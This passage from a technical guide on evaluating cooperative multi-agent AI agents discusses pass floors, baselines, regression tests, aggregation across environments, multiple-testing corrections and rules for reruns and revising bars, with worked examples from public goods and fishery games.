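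In its 2022 guidance on drug trials that measure several outcomes, the FDA likewise says that researchers should not change the analysis plan after they have learnt which patients received which treatment and analysed the results. For an evaluator, the equivalent cutoff is the first look at the new agent's scores.

### The rule in settings A, B and C

Suppose an old version and a new one each fill all four seats in the public goods game. The margins in steps 3 and 4 are 5% of the gains from cooperation, and the figures are exact averages.

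| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, old and new | 80%, 80% | 95%, 60% | 90%, 90% |
| Welfare per player, old and new | 14.8, 14.8 | 29, 22 | 11.8, 11.8 |
| Fixed bar of 14 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Floor at 60% of the gains | 13.6, pass | 22, pass | 11.2, pass |
| Random play plus the margin | 13.3, pass | 21, pass | 11.1, pass |
| Fall from the old version, and margin | 0 and 0.3, pass | 7 and 1, fail | 0 and 0.1, pass |

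The threshold of 14 gives the wrong result in two of the three settings. It passes the new version in B, where performance fell, and fails it in C, where the players contribute 90% of their tokens. Setting the threshold at 60% of the gains corrects the result in C, but only the comparison with the old version detects the fall in B.

In a real test, the new version's interval in B would include the floor of 22, so it would probably fail step 2 as well, but only because its welfare happens to be close to the floor. If contributions had fallen to 65%, welfare would be 23 tokens and, with enough episodes, the version would pass step 2 despite losing 6 tokens per player. Raising the floor to 90% of the gains would make the new version fail in B, but it would also make it fail in A, where nothing has changed.

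The guard does not apply here because there are no co-players, so a suite also needs scenarios in which the new version plays alongside other agents.

### A better version that still destroys the resource

The opposite failure can happen in the five-agent fishery. Suppose the old version's agents empty the 100-ton lake in the first month and get 20 tons each. The new version's agents take 12 tons each per month. The remaining fish double after each month's catch, so the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which the agents finish. They catch 32 tons each in total.

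The new version improves on the old one by 60%. It also beats a simple policy of taking 15 tons a month, which empties the lake in two months and earns 25 tons per agent. If the rule used only these comparisons, the new version would pass easily. But it falls short of a floor set at 60% of the gains, which is 80 tons, and it also fails a requirement that the fish survive the year.

A strong baseline, such as fishing at the sustainable limit, would also have exposed the problem. The evaluator can use such a baseline only if somebody has already found a good policy, but can set a survival requirement without one.

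### When the verdicts conflict

A report should give separate verdicts for the floor and the comparisons, because each combination of verdicts calls for a different response. In the table, "comparisons" covers both the baselines and the earlier versions.

| Floor | Comparisons | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent cooperates well, or the whole test is too easy | Confirm that a constant defector and a deliberately damaged copy both fail, then apply the guards |
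| Pass | Fail | Cooperation has fallen from a high level, as in B; or a baseline scores well by exploiting its co-players | Apply the guards to the baseline. If it passes them, look for the change that made the agent worse |
| Fail | Pass | The predecessor and baselines are weak, as in the fishery; or the floor is out of reach, like the bar of 14 in C | Run a competent policy. If it clears the floor, improve the agent; if not, recalculate W* or try another policy |
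| Fail | Fail | The agent cooperates badly, or the environment or software has changed | Rerun the pinned version. If it no longer gets its usual score, repair the test before judging the agent |

When verdicts conflict, the evaluator should not choose whichever seems more reasonable. If the floor proves unreachable, the evaluator should correct it in a new version of the rule and apply that version to every agent.

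### Which criterion should dominate

A software test should usually use a fixed threshold, because the developers control the environment and don't have to run a second agent. The threshold should be well below the usual result. Suppose that agents in setting B normally earn 29 tokens, with a standard deviation of 4 between episodes. With 20 episodes and a threshold of 25, the test almost never fails unchanged code and almost always catches a fall to 22. It would miss a fall to 27, which the slower comparison between versions is meant to catch.

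A benchmark claim should depend on the comparison with strong baselines, because the claim is comparative. The absolute threshold matters only if the researchers also claim that their agents have solved the problem. In the Concordia contest, for example, Smith and colleagues found only a few agents clearly better than the rational baseline. The developers of those agents could claim an improvement, but not that the agents were fit to use.

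For a release decision, the floor and the guards should come first. An agent that empties a fishery harms the people who depend on it, even if other agents would have emptied it sooner. The comparison with baselines matters more if a worse agent is already in use, since replacing it could reduce the harm. Even then, the evaluator should consider withdrawing the old agent without releasing the new one.

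Version tracking should depend on the comparison with the previous and pinned versions, because developers want to know about a drop in performance even when the agent remains well above the floor. The rule still needs the floor in case the pinned version was poor.

### Combining results across environments

Averaging scores across a suite can hide a large drop in one environment. If an update raises contributions to 100% in A and C but lowers them from 95% to 60% in B, the mean share of the gains falls only from 88.3% to 86.7%, well within a margin of 5 percentage points. In a suite of twenty environments, the same drop in one would lower the mean by less than 2 points even if nothing else improved.

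One or a few environments can also make an agent look better than it is, as when teams in the Melting Pot contest won through high scores on a few substrates. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports that one learning method appeared far superior on average across Atari games entirely because of its score in Zaxxon.

The median avoids this problem but has a worse one for safety. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. They suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Scores above the target count as equal to it, so the gains in A and C could not offset the loss in B. With a target of 80%, the update above would raise the gap from 0 to 6.7 percentage points.

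Another approach is to combine rankings instead of scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adapts voting methods to do this, treating each task's ranking of the agents as a vote. The evaluator does not need to put the scores on a common scale. Smith and colleagues ranked their contestants mainly by Elo, a rating system based on pairwise results, and checked the ranking with three voting methods. The same three agents ranked highest each time.

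Rankings are useful for a contest but unsafe for a pass rule, because they discard the size of each difference. If an update raises contributions by 1 point in environments A and C and lowers them by 35 points in B, the new version still ranks higher in two of the three environments. The top-ranked agent may also cooperate badly.

Averages can hide differences between kinds of environment, too. Pant and Yu found that independent training led in the trust and collective-action groups, while training with shared information led in the mutual-dependence group. In the reciprocity group, the difference was too small to be sure which led. A single average would have shown only the overall winner.

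The safest policy is to give a verdict in each environment and use the mean only as a summary. Requiring a pass in every environment means judging the agent by its worst result, which is noisy. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.8 in all twenty environments, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest measured score will be about 0.71 on average. If the evaluator requires every measured score to reach 0.7, this agent fails 37% of the time. With four times as many episodes, it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

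### False alarms in a large suite

The same problem affects any rule with many tests. If each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a good agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Lowering the error rate of each test requires more episodes. The next table applies the earlier paired-seed regression test, with its margin of 1 token in setting B, to a version whose performance has not changed.

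| Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 20 | Paired episodes per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 51 |
| 95% | 36% | 84 |
| 98.9% | 80% | 116 |
| 99.75% | 95% | 146 |

A test that seems adequate in one environment would therefore reject 99% of unchanged versions if the rule required them to pass it in all twenty. Slightly more than doubling the number of episodes raises an unchanged version's chance of passing all twenty from 1% to 80%. Results for the same agent are often correlated across environments, and when they are, false alarms will be less common than in the table.

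Requiring a pass in every environment does not make it easier for a bad version to pass the suite. A version that has fallen by the full margin in even one environment has at most a 2.5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing the suite. The FDA makes the same point about drugs that have to succeed on several outcomes. It recommends larger trials to offset the higher chance that an effective drug fails, and rejects relaxing the standard for each outcome.

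The danger is reversed when one success is enough. Suppose researchers claim that a new training method is better because it beat the baseline in at least one of twenty environments. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false win, a method that is no better has a 40% chance of winning somewhere. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017), an earlier draft of the guidance, lists standard corrections for this:

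- The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the twenty may have only a 0.125% chance of a false win.
- The Holm procedure applies that strict limit to the strongest result. If it passes, the next strongest faces one nineteenth of the permitted error, then one eighteenth, and so on until a result fails.
- The fixed-sequence method tests the environments in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 2.5%, and stops at the first failure.

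Corrections also suit a monitoring system that raises an alarm whenever cooperation falls significantly in any environment, but they make real falls harder to detect. With 100 paired episodes in setting B, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off when the measured fall reaches 0.42 tokens. Dividing that rate by twenty raises the threshold to 0.71 tokens. A release rule should use more episodes instead of a correction, because missing a real fall is a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

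### Rules for running a test again

Evaluators can also handle false alarms by rerunning failed tests, under the same conditions as a second regression test. A workable rule is to allow one rerun per environment, but none if the first result already proves that performance fell by more than the margin.

With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a good agent then fails a given environment only if both runs give a false alarm, which happens 0.25% of the time. Across twenty environments, its chance of failing at least one drops from 64% to about 5%. However, a version that has fallen by the full margin in one environment also gets a second chance there, which raises its probability of passing from 2.5% to nearly 5%. Using a 97.5% interval instead of a 95% one in both runs brings this back to about 2.5%, but each run then needs more episodes.

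Submitting several versions has the same effect as running one version several times. If a developer submits three versions that have all fallen by the full margin in one environment, the chance that at least one passes there is about 7%. The evaluator should record every attempt, including withdrawn ones.

### Revising bars and baselines

The evaluator has good reason to write a new version of the rule if the environment's payoffs, length or co-players change, if somebody finds a policy that beats the estimate of W*, or if a baseline turns out to have a bug. An agent's failure is not a reason by itself, but it can lead the evaluator to discover one.

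A test can also become too easy. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates on most of 14 popular StarCraft maps were at or near 100%. Such a test can no longer show which new method is better, but it can still reveal a regression. The evaluator can therefore keep the old environments to track versions and add harder ones to support benchmark claims.

If only the anchors or the floor have changed, the evaluator can keep old results comparable by rescoring every agent from its stored raw results. Suppose the evaluator first estimated W* in setting B at 28 tokens, so that the floor at 60% of the gains was 20.8. If somebody then finds a policy that earns 30, the floor rises to 22, and an agent that earned 21.5 passes the first version of the rule but fails the second. The record should show both verdicts with their version numbers, because the original decision was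 correct under the rule in force at the time.

If the environment has changed, the evaluator has to rerun the pinned version, the baselines and a few earlier agents in the new environment, not just rescore them, and compare new agents with those results. If the pinned version earned 29 tokens in the old environment and earns 27 in the new one, the evaluator shouldn't subtract 2 tokens from every old score, because the change may have affected other agents differently.

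Changing how evaluators calculate a score can be just as disruptive. Agarwal and colleagues describe a learning method called CURL, whose published results were based on the highest scores reached in evaluations, while other researchers reported performance at the end of training. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER's results were far above CURL's published ones. Stored final scores can't be converted from one scoring method to the other, so evaluators should also keep each episode's results and the saved agents.

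An evaluator who replaces the pinned version with a better one should keep the old one in the suite for at least one more release, so that the two series of results overlap.
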